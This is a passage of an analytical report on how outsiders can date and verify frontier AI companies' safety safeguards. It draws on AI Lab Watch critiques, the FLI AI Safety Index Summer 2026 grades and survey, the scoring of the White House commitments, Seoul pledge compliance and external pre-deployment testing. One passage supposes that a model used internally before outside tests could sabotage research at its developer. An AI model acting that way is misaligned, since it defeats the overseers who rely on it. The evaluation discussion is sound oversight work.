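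OpenAI's report on its model o3 is the clearest case. OpenAI said that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, and so had not yet crossed its "High" risk threshold. To support this, the company reported four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory problem-solving. o3 matched or substantially outperformed human experts on three of them. On the fourth, it did so well that OpenAI described the test as nearing saturation, the point at which strong models all score too high to be told apart.

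OpenAI didn't explain how its model could match experts on these tests yet still not be much help to a novice. The company didn't say what score would have counted as crossing the threshold, or how test results translate into practical help. There may be a good explanation, such as that a novice given expert answers might still fail at the laboratory work. But in that case, high scores on written tests don't settle whether the model would help a novice, and OpenAI's conclusion must rest on other evidence or reasoning, which it didn't publish.

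Under an if-then commitment, stronger safeguards are due from the first model that crosses the threshold. In July 2025, OpenAI said for the first time that one of its models, ChatGPT Agent, might have dangerous biological capabilities. Since OpenAI hadn't stated what test result would count as crossing the threshold, outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards arrived on time or were already due with the earlier o3.

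AI Lab Watch makes similar complaints about other companies. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no dangerous capabilities in this area, but it published only six multiple-choice tests, with no human comparison. Anthropic decided in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 might need strong safeguards and that Claude Sonnet 4 did not, but it mostly did not explain what its thresholds meant or which tests it had based the decision on.

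Stein-Perlman also argued that companies underestimate their models through poor elicitation, meaning that testers don't get the best performance the models are capable of. Meta reported low scores for a model on a set of cybersecurity tests, but when other researchers let the model reason step by step and use tools, its score on one test rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind changed its result on a test of AI research from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by counting several attempts instead of one. Stein-Perlman says he cherry-picked these examples because companies disclose too little for a systematic comparison, so they don't show how often reported scores are far too low.

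One reader commenting on *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* defended Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that current tests don't require long-term memory, so a model can do well on them and still be much less useful in real work. The reader agreed that Anthropic should explain its reasoning. Stein-Perlman doubted that test results had much influence on companies' safeguards in practice. If he is right, even a well-argued report would be a poor guide to when a safeguard came into use.

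By late August 2025 the companies' position had changed. Four of them now said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities and that safeguards kept the risk down. AI Lab Watch went through the new claims:

| Developer | First model concerned | Safeguards against misuse | Claim about protecting the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Classifiers that block dangerous answers, with decent evidence that they are robust | Highly protected against most attackers, including organised cybercrime groups |
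| OpenAI | ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | Classifiers, with decent evidence that they are robust | Risks "sufficiently minimized", with no attackers named |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Classifiers, with almost no information about them | Meets the security level that its framework recommends |
| xAI | Grok 4, released July 2025 | "Filters", with no description | Secure against a motivated non-state actor |

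All of these are self-disclosures, so they can support "implemented" but not "verified". Stein-Perlman thought some of the classifiers would probably be adequate when switched on, but he couldn't tell whether they were always on. He considered xAI's security claim very implausible, since even Google doesn't claim as much.

Shortly before Anthropic had to meet its security standard for model weights, it weakened the standard by excluding insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that handle the weights. Stein-Perlman presumes it did this because it couldn't meet the old standard. A dated record should include this change, not only "security standard met, May 2025."

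xAI's filters show how the two sites can work together. The scorecard gave the company 0% for misuse prevention on 13 July 2025, and in August xAI said that it had deployed filters against biological and chemical weapons. It would be tempting to conclude that xAI added them in between. But the 0% shows only that Stein-Perlman had found nothing to credit by that date, and Grok 4 may have had filters from its first day. The evidence supports "reported as implemented by August 2025", with the start of the adoption interval left open.

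## Expert panels and company surveys: the FLI AI Safety Index

An external tracker can ask a company such as xAI when it switched on its filters. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, does something similar in the survey for its AI Safety Index. The latest grades are from the fourth edition, Summer 2026, which came out in July 2026. FLI's home page shows no later edition.

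### From evidence to grade

The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies: the five best-known developers, the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and Mistral, the leading European developer. The institute picked them mainly from a public leaderboard of AI models as it stood on 11 April 2026, and wanted at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia.

It then collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains:

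- risk assessment (6 indicators), or how the company and outsiders tested its current best model;
- current harms (9), which covers scores on public safety tests, watermarking, privacy, incidents and military use;
- safety frameworks (4), judged on criteria from SaferAI;
- existential safety (4), meaning plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities;
- governance and accountability (4), which covers company structure and protection for whistleblowers;
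- information sharing (10), which covers what the company publishes, which voluntary codes it has joined and where it stands on regulation.

Staff at the Future of Life Institute emailed the survey on 20 April 2026 and gathered evidence until 3 June. They arranged the evidence in grading sheets by company and indicator. For example, the sheets list four tests of the ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to do AI research, including one that used 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments. The corresponding entry for xAI's Grok 4.1 is "Not Mentioned". One reviewer cited this among the "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment, and xAI received a D- in that domain.

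Seven reviewers received the sheets, among them Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford. They graded only the domains that matched their expertise, using a written scale from A to F. An A counts as 4.0, a B as 3.0 and so on, and a plus or minus moves the grade by 0.3. The rest is averaging:

- Domain score = average of the grades from the reviewers who graded that domain
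- Overall score = average of the six domain scores

Reviewers could give each indicator within a domain as much weight as they liked. Anyone can calculate how much a promise to halt development adds to the total in SaferAI's ratings, but not in the Index, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential and doesn't publish the reviewers' weights. If a company started paying outsiders to find flaws in its models, its risk assessment grade might rise a lot or not at all.

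### The grades for Summer 2026

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance and accountability | Information sharing | Overall score | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | **2.66** | **C+** |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | **2.28** | **C** |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | **2.01** | **C** |
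| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | **1.32** | **D+** |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | **0.88** | **D-** |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | **0.87** | **D-** |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | **0.65** | **F** |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | **0.47** | **F** |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | **0.33** | **F** |

The overall letter grades appear to be rounded down. OpenAI gets a C because its score of 2.28 is just below 2.3, the value of a C+, although one passage in the Future of Life Institute's report calls it a C+. If all seven reviewers graded a domain and one of them had given OpenAI a full grade higher, its overall score would have risen by 1 ÷ 7 ÷ 6, or about 0.024, probably enough for a C+. A one-letter difference between two companies, or between two editions, can therefore result from one reviewer's grade in one domain.

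Grades often vary more between domains than between companies. Anthropic's best and worst grades, B+ for information sharing and D+ for existential safety, are two grade points apart, about the same as the gap between Anthropic's and xAI's overall grades. Existential safety is the industry's weakest domain, and six companies failed it. According to the reviewers, even the top three had no explicit safety strategy and scored higher mainly because of their research and their support for outside researchers.

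Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, so a company can raise its overall score by publishing more without adding a safeguard to any model. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

### What the companies said in the survey

The survey is more useful for dating safeguards than the grades, because it covers practices that companies rarely describe in public. It has 16 questions on whistleblowing, six on external pre-deployment testing, three on the use of new models inside the company, and nine on frameworks, teams and other practices. (These add up to 34, although the institute's description of its method gives 35.)

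The Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Meta answered that it has a policy for all staff but publishes only a summary. It was also developing a procedure under which employees "will be able to" report breaches of its safety framework confidentially or anonymously. A dated record should therefore list Meta's general policy as reported in use by spring 2026 and the new procedure only as announced.

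In its answer, Anthropic said it had updated its policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy and released the update to staff in February 2026. The new version added reporting channels and a way to ask informally about a possible breach. Dating this safeguard from the day the document appeared on Anthropic's website could give too late a date, since employees may have had it first.

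OpenAI's survey answers indicate gaps in its whistleblowing policy. The company ticked four of the five listed kinds of concern as explicitly covered, leaving out misleading statements about AI capabilities to regulators, evaluators or the public. It also didn't tick former employees among the people protected from retaliation. Anthropic and Meta ticked every item on both lists.

But a company with a good policy can still treat its employees badly. The reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids someone to criticise the company, and for other cases of suppressing dissent. Evidence of this kind usually has to come from journalists or the employees themselves.

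When asked about its ties with outside testers, OpenAI listed three organisations with no financial, governance or commercial ties to it: METR, the UK's AI Security Institute, and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models. METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly because it was short of capacity and had a longer project with OpenAI under way. The two government bodies were therefore the only testers of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI described as free of all three kinds of tie. OpenAI also gives testers free use of its models, which it doesn't regard as a financial incentive. Google DeepMind pays its testers and says the payment never depends on their conclusions.

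The testers can't always publish what they find. OpenAI requires them to get approval before publishing pre-release results, and it has the final say over what goes into its system cards. Some full findings stay private, including some from government testers. Outsiders may therefore have tested for a particular danger even if the system card includes no such test.

The answers also show that the term "pre-deployment" can mislead. Companies often let their own staff use a model widely before releasing it to the public. OpenAI said that outsiders finished testing its model only after this broad internal use had begun. Such tests could still protect the public from a model that helps criminals, but they could not prevent a model from sabotaging research inside OpenAI before the tests were finished. One other company said that its external tests came first. The institute overlooks that answer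 in its summary and calls OpenAI the only company to disclose the order.

The most valuable answers may be those in which a company admits that it lacks a safeguard. OpenAI said that it had no written policy requiring it to notify outside authorities when tests show that a model exceeds the company's threshold for unacceptable risk. Z.ai said that it had commissioned no independent testing of its model before release. Companies seldom publish such admissions, and without them the adoption interval has no clear start. If OpenAI adopted a notification policy in January 2027, a tracker could date the adoption to between spring 2026 and that month. These admissions are still self-disclosed, but a company has little reason to falsely claim that it lacks a safeguard.

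### One question and five answers

The Future of Life Institute asked companies how much of their safety framework they had put into practice, which is close to what someone tracking adoption wants to know. All five respondents answered the question.

| Company | Answer | Panel's grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Published and fully implemented | C |
| Anthropic | Published and substantially implemented | B- |
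| Meta | Published and substantially implemented | C- |
| OpenAI | Published, implementation in progress | C+ |
| Z.ai | No framework published yet | D- |

The middle column can't be used to rank the companies, because a company that promises little can finish implementing its framework sooner than one that promises a lot. Companies may also differ in how strictly they read the question. OpenAI may have chosen "in progress" because a few measures were unfinished, while another company in the same position might have chosen "substantially implemented".

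Google DeepMind also qualified its answer, saying it had implemented everything required by the policy "and the risks we have detected". That could leave out any safeguard whose threshold its models haven't reached.

"Substantially implemented" is even harder to use. The form defines it as having most measures in operation and includes a part for the company to name the missing ones, with a timeline. Anthropic and Meta both left that part blank. If 18 of a framework's 20 measures are in operation, a reader who doesn't know which two are missing can't mark any particular measure as implemented.

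None of the five companies gave a date for any measure. Google DeepMind named the version of its framework, 3.1, so its answer applies to a specific text. The survey went out on 20 April and evidence collection closed on 3 June, so a record can use "by 3 June 2026" as the latest possible start date for any measure a company had in operation when it answered. To learn more, the institute would have to ask about individual safeguards and when each came into use.

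### The companies that did not answer

Four of the nine companies didn't return the 2026 survey: Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and, for the first time since the Index began, xAI. The other five did. Five companies also answered in the previous edition, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). Because xAI was one of them, at least one of the 2026 respondents had not answered in 2025. The survey evidence for the two years therefore doesn't cover the same set of companies, even though the number of replies is unchanged.

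The five companies that answered the survey also received the five highest scores. Companies with better practices may be more willing to answer. Answering may also improve a company's grade, because the survey gives reviewers evidence they wouldn't otherwise have and taking part is one of the ten indicators for information sharing.

This indicator could change a company's grade or rank. As a rough calculation, if every reviewer of the domain weighted its ten indicators equally, raising this one from an F to an A would add 0.4 to the domain score and 0.4 ÷ 6, or about 0.07, to the overall score. xAI missed a D- by 0.05, and Z.ai finished ahead of Alibaba Cloud by 0.01. Reviewers don't have to use equal weights, so nobody can tell whether the survey decided either result, but the companies' order near the bottom is weak evidence about their safeguards.

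Some non-response is less visible. Companies could skip any question, and both Google DeepMind and Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing section by answering that nothing had changed since the previous year. A reader has to find the earlier survey to use that answer. The answer extends the old evidence to 2026, but only if the company fully answered the same question the first time.

### Which indicators can have a date

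Some of the 37 indicators concern events with specific dates. Others require a judgement about quality, and practice does not change from bad to good on a single day. The dated events can go directly into an adoption record, provided the record also shows what each event establishes.

| Indicator | Event to date | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice; Seoul commitments | The company signs | Announced |
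| Whistleblowing policy transparency | The company publishes its policy | Specified |
| System prompt transparency | The company publishes the standing instructions it gives its model | Implemented, since publishing is the practice |
| Bug bounties | The company starts paying outsiders who report flaws | Implemented |
| External pre-deployment testing | Outsiders test a named model | Implemented for that model |

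The grading sheets are a good place to look for such events, but they mostly show what was true by 3 June 2026. For example, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic was the only company to publish both its system prompts and a specification of how its models should behave. A reader who wants to know when Anthropic began publishing both would still need to find the first published version of each.

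Neither the strength of a company's plan for existential safety nor its reporting culture has a comparable date. Reviewers disagreed about how to treat missing evidence on reporting culture. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some saw little to evaluate, while others noted that no cases of retaliation had been reported. The grade for reporting culture could therefore change because a different reviewer graded the domain.

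Even the answer to a yes-or-no question can depend on a definition. The institute reports that no company ran a human uplift trial on the flagship models it examined. Such a trial compares how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the model's help. Yet the grading sheet for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro mentions early results from a laboratory uplift trial, apparently carried over from a report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. The company told the institute that it regards Gemini 3 Pro as its last "new" flagship under its safety framework. A tracker that covers only the newest model would therefore record no trial, while one that accepts Google DeepMind's definition might record one. Trackers can avoid this ambiguity by naming the model used in each trial.

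### What the panel cannot see

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify what companies report and must assume that official reports are truthful. The panel's seven experts can notice that a claim is vague or conflicts with other evidence, but if a company falsely reports that it monitors its models, all seven may believe it, so their agreement wouldn't be independent evidence of monitoring.

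Like SaferAI's researchers, the institute acknowledges that it can't easily separate poor transparency from poor practice. This is especially hard for companies in China, which may follow draft laws and government standards instead of publishing voluntary promises. The grading sheets include a summary of Chinese rules to help reviewers. This may make the grades fairer, but a government requirement shows only what a company was supposed to do, so it isn't evidence of when the company did it.

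The Index covers how companies assess the cybersecurity risks that their models create, but leaves out spending on weight security. A company could test thoroughly whether its model can break into other people's computers while leaving the model easy to steal. The risk assessment grade is therefore not evidence of whether, or when, a company secured its weights.

Critics could also object that the institute isn't a neutral examiner. It campaigns on AI risk, lobbies governments and chooses the reviewers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quoted the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, as saying at the release of the results that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". One of the reviewers, Sneha Revanur, leads an organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development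 of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe, a policy that a company could reject even if it used every known safeguard.

In its defence, the institute says that it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, that the reviewers do the grading themselves, and that anyone can read the evidence they used. The public evidence is the strongest of these points, and it even lets readers catch the institute's own mistakes. In the published survey, OpenAI's answer on whether it had changed its model after the final safety tests is a copy of Google DeepMind's, including a reference to "3.1 Pro". According to the grading sheet, OpenAI released the same version that it tested. A careful reader can see that the survey entry is wrong and leave it out of a record.

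The defence is weaker for the grades. The institute chose the reviewers, the indicators and the evidence on the sheets. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the ranking would change without the reviewers who campaign for regulation. Someone who wants to know when a company adopted a safeguard can avoid most of this dispute by following the links in the sheets to the company's own documents. For example, the date OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy doesn't depend on what Tegmark or the panel thinks of the company.

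## Checks of whether companies kept their promises

An assessor who checks whether a company kept its own promises doesn't have to decide what good practice is. A company may reject a tracker's views on superintelligence, but it has little reason to object to a check on whether it started the bug bounty it promised the White House. The promise is also dated, so everyone knows when the company made it.

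The assessor has to decide what the promise means. In one of the White House commitments, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", advancing privacy and protecting children. Neither the company nor an outsider can tell from that wording how much a company must do to keep the promise.

### From eight promises to 30 criteria

Wang and colleagues checked the White House commitments for all 16 companies that had signed them. They divided the eight commitments into 30 criteria, each a phrase copied from the text, and gave every company a 1 or a 0 on each. The commitment to protect model weights, for example, became three criteria:

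| Phrase in the commitment | What earned the point | Who earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Working with the weights in "an appropriately secure environment" | Controls that protect the weights in particular, not just good general cybersecurity | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| "A robust insider threat detection program" | A programme that covers the company's models or AI services | Anthropic |
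| Limiting access to "those whose job function requires it" | Limits on access to the weights, not only to data or code | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |

A company could keep this promise in full and still score zero. Cohere said it limited access to its cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools to employees who needed it for their role, but it got no point because it didn't mention the model weights. The omission may reflect a gap in Cohere's security or only in what it reported. On red-teaming, Salesforce reported 19 internal exercises but scored 0 because it didn't say whether they covered misuse, risks to society and national security.

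Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about weight security could help thieves, but they note that at least one company met each of the three criteria, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger.

A point doesn't always mean that a safeguard was in use. Meta scored 0 on insider threats because it had stated only an intention to detect them. Anthropic scored a point because its Responsible Scaling Policy refers to an insider risk programme as part of a security standard. In a record with five statuses, Meta's safeguard counts as announced, and Anthropic's counts as specified until a document shows that the programme is running.

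### What counted as evidence

Wang and colleagues accepted only what a company had deliberately published about itself by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, model cards and policies. They ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis. They consider this fairer because each company controls its own score by deciding what to publish.

Newspaper investigations could not lower a company's score. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even when the company did something else that undermined it. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores can therefore show that a company has documented some effort to keep a promise, but not that it broke one.

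The evidence rules also limit what readers can learn from the scores about when a company adopted a practice. To find extra documents, the researchers asked an AI search tool what each company had done "since the beginning of 2023", half a year before any company signed. A company could therefore earn a point for something it was already doing when it made the promise. A score of 1 supports the claim that a practice was reported by the end of 2024, but readers have to get the adoption date from the document cited beside the score.

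Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI each earned the point for external red-teaming by taking part in a single event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge in 2023. But the companies had promised a red-teaming regime for all major releases of new models within the scope of the commitments. Taking part in one challenge is evidence that outsiders attacked some model in 2023, but not that they tested later releases.

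Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but about half of the final scores are 1s, so two people guessing in that proportion would agree about half the time. That puts 75.6% roughly midway between guesswork and perfect agreement. All four researchers discussed the remaining 117 scores until they agreed, and they say ambiguous wording in the commitments was a main cause of the disagreements.

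The scoring looks stricter in some places than in others. OpenAI got no credit for empowering its trust and safety team because its Safety and Security Committee isn't called a trust and safety team. But it got the point for advancing safety research on the basis of its Preparedness Framework, which is a policy rather than research. Other graders could reasonably have decided both cases the other way.

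### The scores

| Signed | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

The average for all 16 is 53%. (The paper's text gives Palantir and Scale AI 37% each, but its averages match the higher scores in its table of criteria, which appear here.)

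The commitments themselves vary even more:

| Commitment | Criteria | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information on risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Helping outsiders report vulnerabilities | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 23% |

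The top average of 92% is inflated. The commitment covers pictures, video and sound, and Wang and colleagues gave full marks by default to the half of the companies that had no flagship model producing any of these. Anthropic's 80% therefore includes four points for a promise it had no occasion to keep. Among the eight companies that did make such models, the average is about 84%, still the highest for any commitment. Apple is the exception, with zero. It had said that it intended to label AI-generated images, but the researchers found no evidence that it was doing so.

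A similar default raises the average score for protecting weights, which is still the lowest in the table. Palantir received all three points because, as far as the researchers knew, it wasn't a frontier developer. Without those points, the average falls from 23% to 17%, the figure in the paper's abstract. Someone who compared the two numbers without knowing about Palantir might think that companies had improved. A dated record should mark such cases "not applicable", because a default point isn't evidence of a safeguard.

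Commitments with more criteria count for more in the overall scores, although nobody chose this weighting. Public reporting has seven of the 30 criteria and model weight security has three, because the White House listed more things to report. If all eight commitments counted equally, the average would fall to 49%, and the same six companies would still score highest.

### Why earlier signatories score higher

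Those six companies are also the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Each scored at least 66%, while no company outside the Forum scored above 60%. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in the month they signed the commitments, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

Six of the seven companies that signed in July 2023 therefore belong to the Forum, so the "early signatory" finding largely repeats the finding about Forum members. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better. They acknowledge that these companies also had more time to publish documents, but think this matters less because the September signatories also had over 15 months.

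The paper is probably right that extra time doesn't explain the July group's higher scores. That group had a head start of only about two months, and Inflection, which was part of it, scored 37%, below the September average. Apple had only five months, which may well have hurt its score, but it isn't in either of the two larger groups being compared.

Inflection is also the only company that signed early but did not join the Forum. Its low score suggests that signing early made little difference by itself, though one company is weak evidence.

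Forum members scored higher partly because membership alone earned each company two points, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a body that shares information on risks. Without those two criteria, members average 72.6% and the other companies 42.1%. The gap shrinks from 33.7 to 30.5 percentage points, so most of it has some other cause.

Larger disclosure teams could be that cause, since nearly every point requires writing and publishing a document. The study has no data on the size of these teams. Company size is a poor substitute, because Apple, IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce can all afford plenty of writers and none scored above 53%, while the much smaller Anthropic scored 80%.

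The scores for individual commitments suggest that a lack of people to write documents does not alone explain why companies outside the Forum score lower. Forum members average 81% on public reporting and the others 54%, but on red-teaming the averages are 67% and 17%. A staff shortage would presumably hurt public reporting just as much as red-teaming. The other companies describe what their models can do but publish much less about attempts to make those models misbehave.

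This fits the researchers' explanation somewhat better than the one about disclosure teams, but it isn't conclusive. Customers ask for product descriptions and rarely for red-teaming reports, so a company with few writers might produce only the description, even if it had done the tests.

### Who kept the Seoul pledge

The Seoul pledge to publish a safety framework by the summit in France in February 2025 looks much easier to check, because a document either exists or doesn't. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a public list of the frameworks, shows what the sixteen original signatories had published in early 2025:

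| Original signatories | What they had published |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | A safety framework |
| xAI | A draft framework |
| IBM | A summary of its existing AI governance practices |
| Samsung | A safety framework for AI that runs on devices |
| Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | No framework |

The sixteen companies had each promised a framework "focused on severe risks". IBM and Samsung had each published a safety document, but METR does not count either as such a framework, which leaves six companies without one. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, reported in 2026 that it still had no framework.

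The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, reads the pledge more strictly and finds more failures. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker gives the sixteen companies letter grades. In February 2025 the nonprofit announced that ten of them had not publicly fulfilled every component of the pledge. Six received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The ten included Mistral, which had no framework, but also Meta and xAI, which had published something.

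Ten of the sixteen companies thus kept the pledge if a draft counts, nine if it doesn't, and six if the framework must also contain everything the companies promised. All three counts describe roughly the same month, so the difference comes from how much of the pledge an assessor tests.

For a dated record, three verdicts are enough if the tracker fixes their meaning in advance:

- **Fulfilled:** the company published a final framework on severe risks by the deadline, and it covers each part of the pledge.
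- **Partial:** the company published a framework, but it was late, a draft or missing some parts.
- **Unfulfilled:** the company published no framework on severe risks.

On this scale, xAI's February 2025 draft was partial and its final version, published in August, was late. Because xAI had removed specific capability thresholds from the final version, a tracker would also need to check whether it still set the thresholds that the pledge requires. Nvidia is harder to classify. It joined the pledge after the summit, and METR lists it among the companies that had not published a framework, but by the end of the year Stelling and colleagues had an Nvidia framework to rate. Whether Nvidia was late depends on whether the deadline applies to companies that joined after it was set.

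Another problem is that some frameworks include conditions that the companies' original pledge did not. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 version that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta promised certain security measures only as far as they were "commercially practicable". Both companies kept the part of their Seoul pledge that required them to publish a framework. But they had also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below their thresholds, with no exception for competition or cost.

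Even a company that fulfils the whole pledge may have poor safeguards. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the text of the pledge doesn't settle where the thresholds should be or whether the protections are sufficient.

Some trackers try to measure how far companies have put their safety frameworks into practice, as well as whether they published them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) lists Anthropic and xAI as having substantially implemented their frameworks, OpenAI as still in progress, and Google DeepMind and Meta as unclear. But the label for Anthropic and xAI is based on the companies' own survey answers. xAI received it a few months after releasing Grok 4 without the model card that would have carried its promised test results. The missing model card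 is stronger evidence of whether xAI kept its promise than the survey answer.

The pledge also covers changes made after publication. In the text from the UK and Republic of Korea governments, the companies agreed to publicly explain any change in their approach and the reasons for it. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a weakened commitment without a log of changes. A company could have met the February 2025 deadline and then broken the same pledge a year later by deleting a paragraph without explanation. A tracker that checked only the deadline would still list the pledge as fulfilled.

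## Tests, incidents and audits: whether an announced safeguard is in place

People outside a company can learn whether a promised safeguard is running only if someone tests the model, sees the safeguard fail or examines the company's internal records. This may not happen until years after the promise, and reading the company's frameworks and pledges more closely is no substitute.

External pre-deployment testing, in which people outside the developer test a model before its release, is a good example to follow because the testers can say whether it happened, whereas only the developer has direct knowledge of most other safeguards.

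| Status | Evidence needed for external pre-deployment testing |
|---|---|
| Announced | The developer promises that outsiders will test its models |
| Specified | The developer says who will test which models, for which dangers and with what access |
| Implemented | The developer reports that outsiders tested a named model before release |
| Verified | The testers confirm that they did |
| Withdrawn | The developer or the testers report that the tests have stopped or become weaker |

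### Promises and practice in 2024

In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that independent experts would test their systems before release. Ten months later, in *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, Stein-Perlman (2024) looked for public evidence that outsiders were evaluating models for dangerous capabilities and found very little. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access to new models since. The only recent case he found was Google DeepMind, which had shared two Gemini models with outside groups, apparently including the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute).

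The companies could reply that they had kept their promise, since the White House text asked for red-teaming and Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all said that outsiders red-teamed their models. Stein-Perlman argues that external red-teaming doesn't replace an external evaluation. In red-teaming, several experts in a field such as bioengineering might each spend about ten hours trying to get a model to behave dangerously. An external evaluation uses largely standardised tests that a specialist team may have spent 10,000 hours developing. If a record has only one entry for "outside testing", a company that invited a few biologists for a day will look the same as one that gave METR early access.

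How much a test shows also depends on the testers' access. Google DeepMind gave the outside groups models with their safety training in place, kept the filters on for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and didn't let the groups train the models further. If testers can't get dangerous help from a model in this state, the model may be incapable of giving it, or the protections may have held against those testers. A more skilled attacker might get past the protections, and a thief who stole the weights could remove them. If testers fail with the protections off, ordinary users will very probably fail too.

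Stein-Perlman suggests that, for each protection, a developer should either switch it off for the testers or openly rely on it when arguing that the model is safe. A test report that followed this rule would also show which safeguards were running during the test.

Developers had some reasons for holding back. Anthropic said that working with METR had required a lot of scientific and engineering support from its staff. A reader of Stein-Perlman's post reported that someone at one of the companies called outside evaluators very slow and said the companies were far better at getting the best performance out of their own models. This may be true, although AI Lab Watch later collected cases in which developers seemed to have underestimated their models. Even if outside evaluators are slower, they can publish results that readers don't have to take on the company's word.

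The 2024 finding covers only public evidence, some of which even a careful search can miss. Stein-Perlman's first version left out the tests of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and he corrected it after a reader pointed this out. His evidence about METR is stronger because METR itself stated on its website that it did not yet have formal arrangements for access to new models. Such a statement from the organisation that would have done the testing gives a tracker much better grounds for recording "absent" than a search that finds nothing.

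Most of what companies had written down in 2024 was also too vague to count as specified. Google DeepMind's framework promised only to "explore how to appropriately involve independent third parties". OpenAI said in February 2023 that independent audits before release were important and that it would give more detail later that year. As far as Stein-Perlman could tell, the only detail it ever gave was that it had shared GPT-4 with METR.

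### Who tests now

Outside testing has since become much more common. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, the UK institute now routinely tests advanced models before public release, on a voluntary basis. The Future of Life Institute attributes OpenAI's lead in risk assessment partly to its varied work with outside testers.

Trackers can also record the terms of a test from the companies' answers to the institute's 2026 survey, which covered payments and other ties. A useful entry would list the model, the tester, any payment, the protections that were on, and who decides what the tester may publish. It should also state whether testing came before the company's own staff began using the model widely, since OpenAI's tests ended only after such use had begun.

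A system card that names an outside tester is enough to rate a safeguard "implemented" but not "verified", because the developer writes the card. A report from the testers is stronger evidence. In April 2026, for example, the UK institute published an evaluation of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the model was the first to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

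The institute was measuring what the model could do, so that evaluation confirms that outsiders tested the model's hacking ability but doesn't verify any filter Anthropic may have placed around the model. Readers can easily misread "tested by the UK institute" as a statement that the model's safeguards work.

### The missing UK test of Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a group of approved partners on 1 September 2026. The Financial Times then reported that the company hadn't given the model to the UK institute beforehand, although comparable American organisations had received it.

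Anthropic declined to comment to the newspaper, according to *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, Minval Politika's Russian-language account of the article. When it announced the model, the company had said that only a set of US organisations could use it and that it was working with the US government to widen access. Anthropic gave the UK institute no explanation, Bloomberg reported in *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, published by Business Standard.

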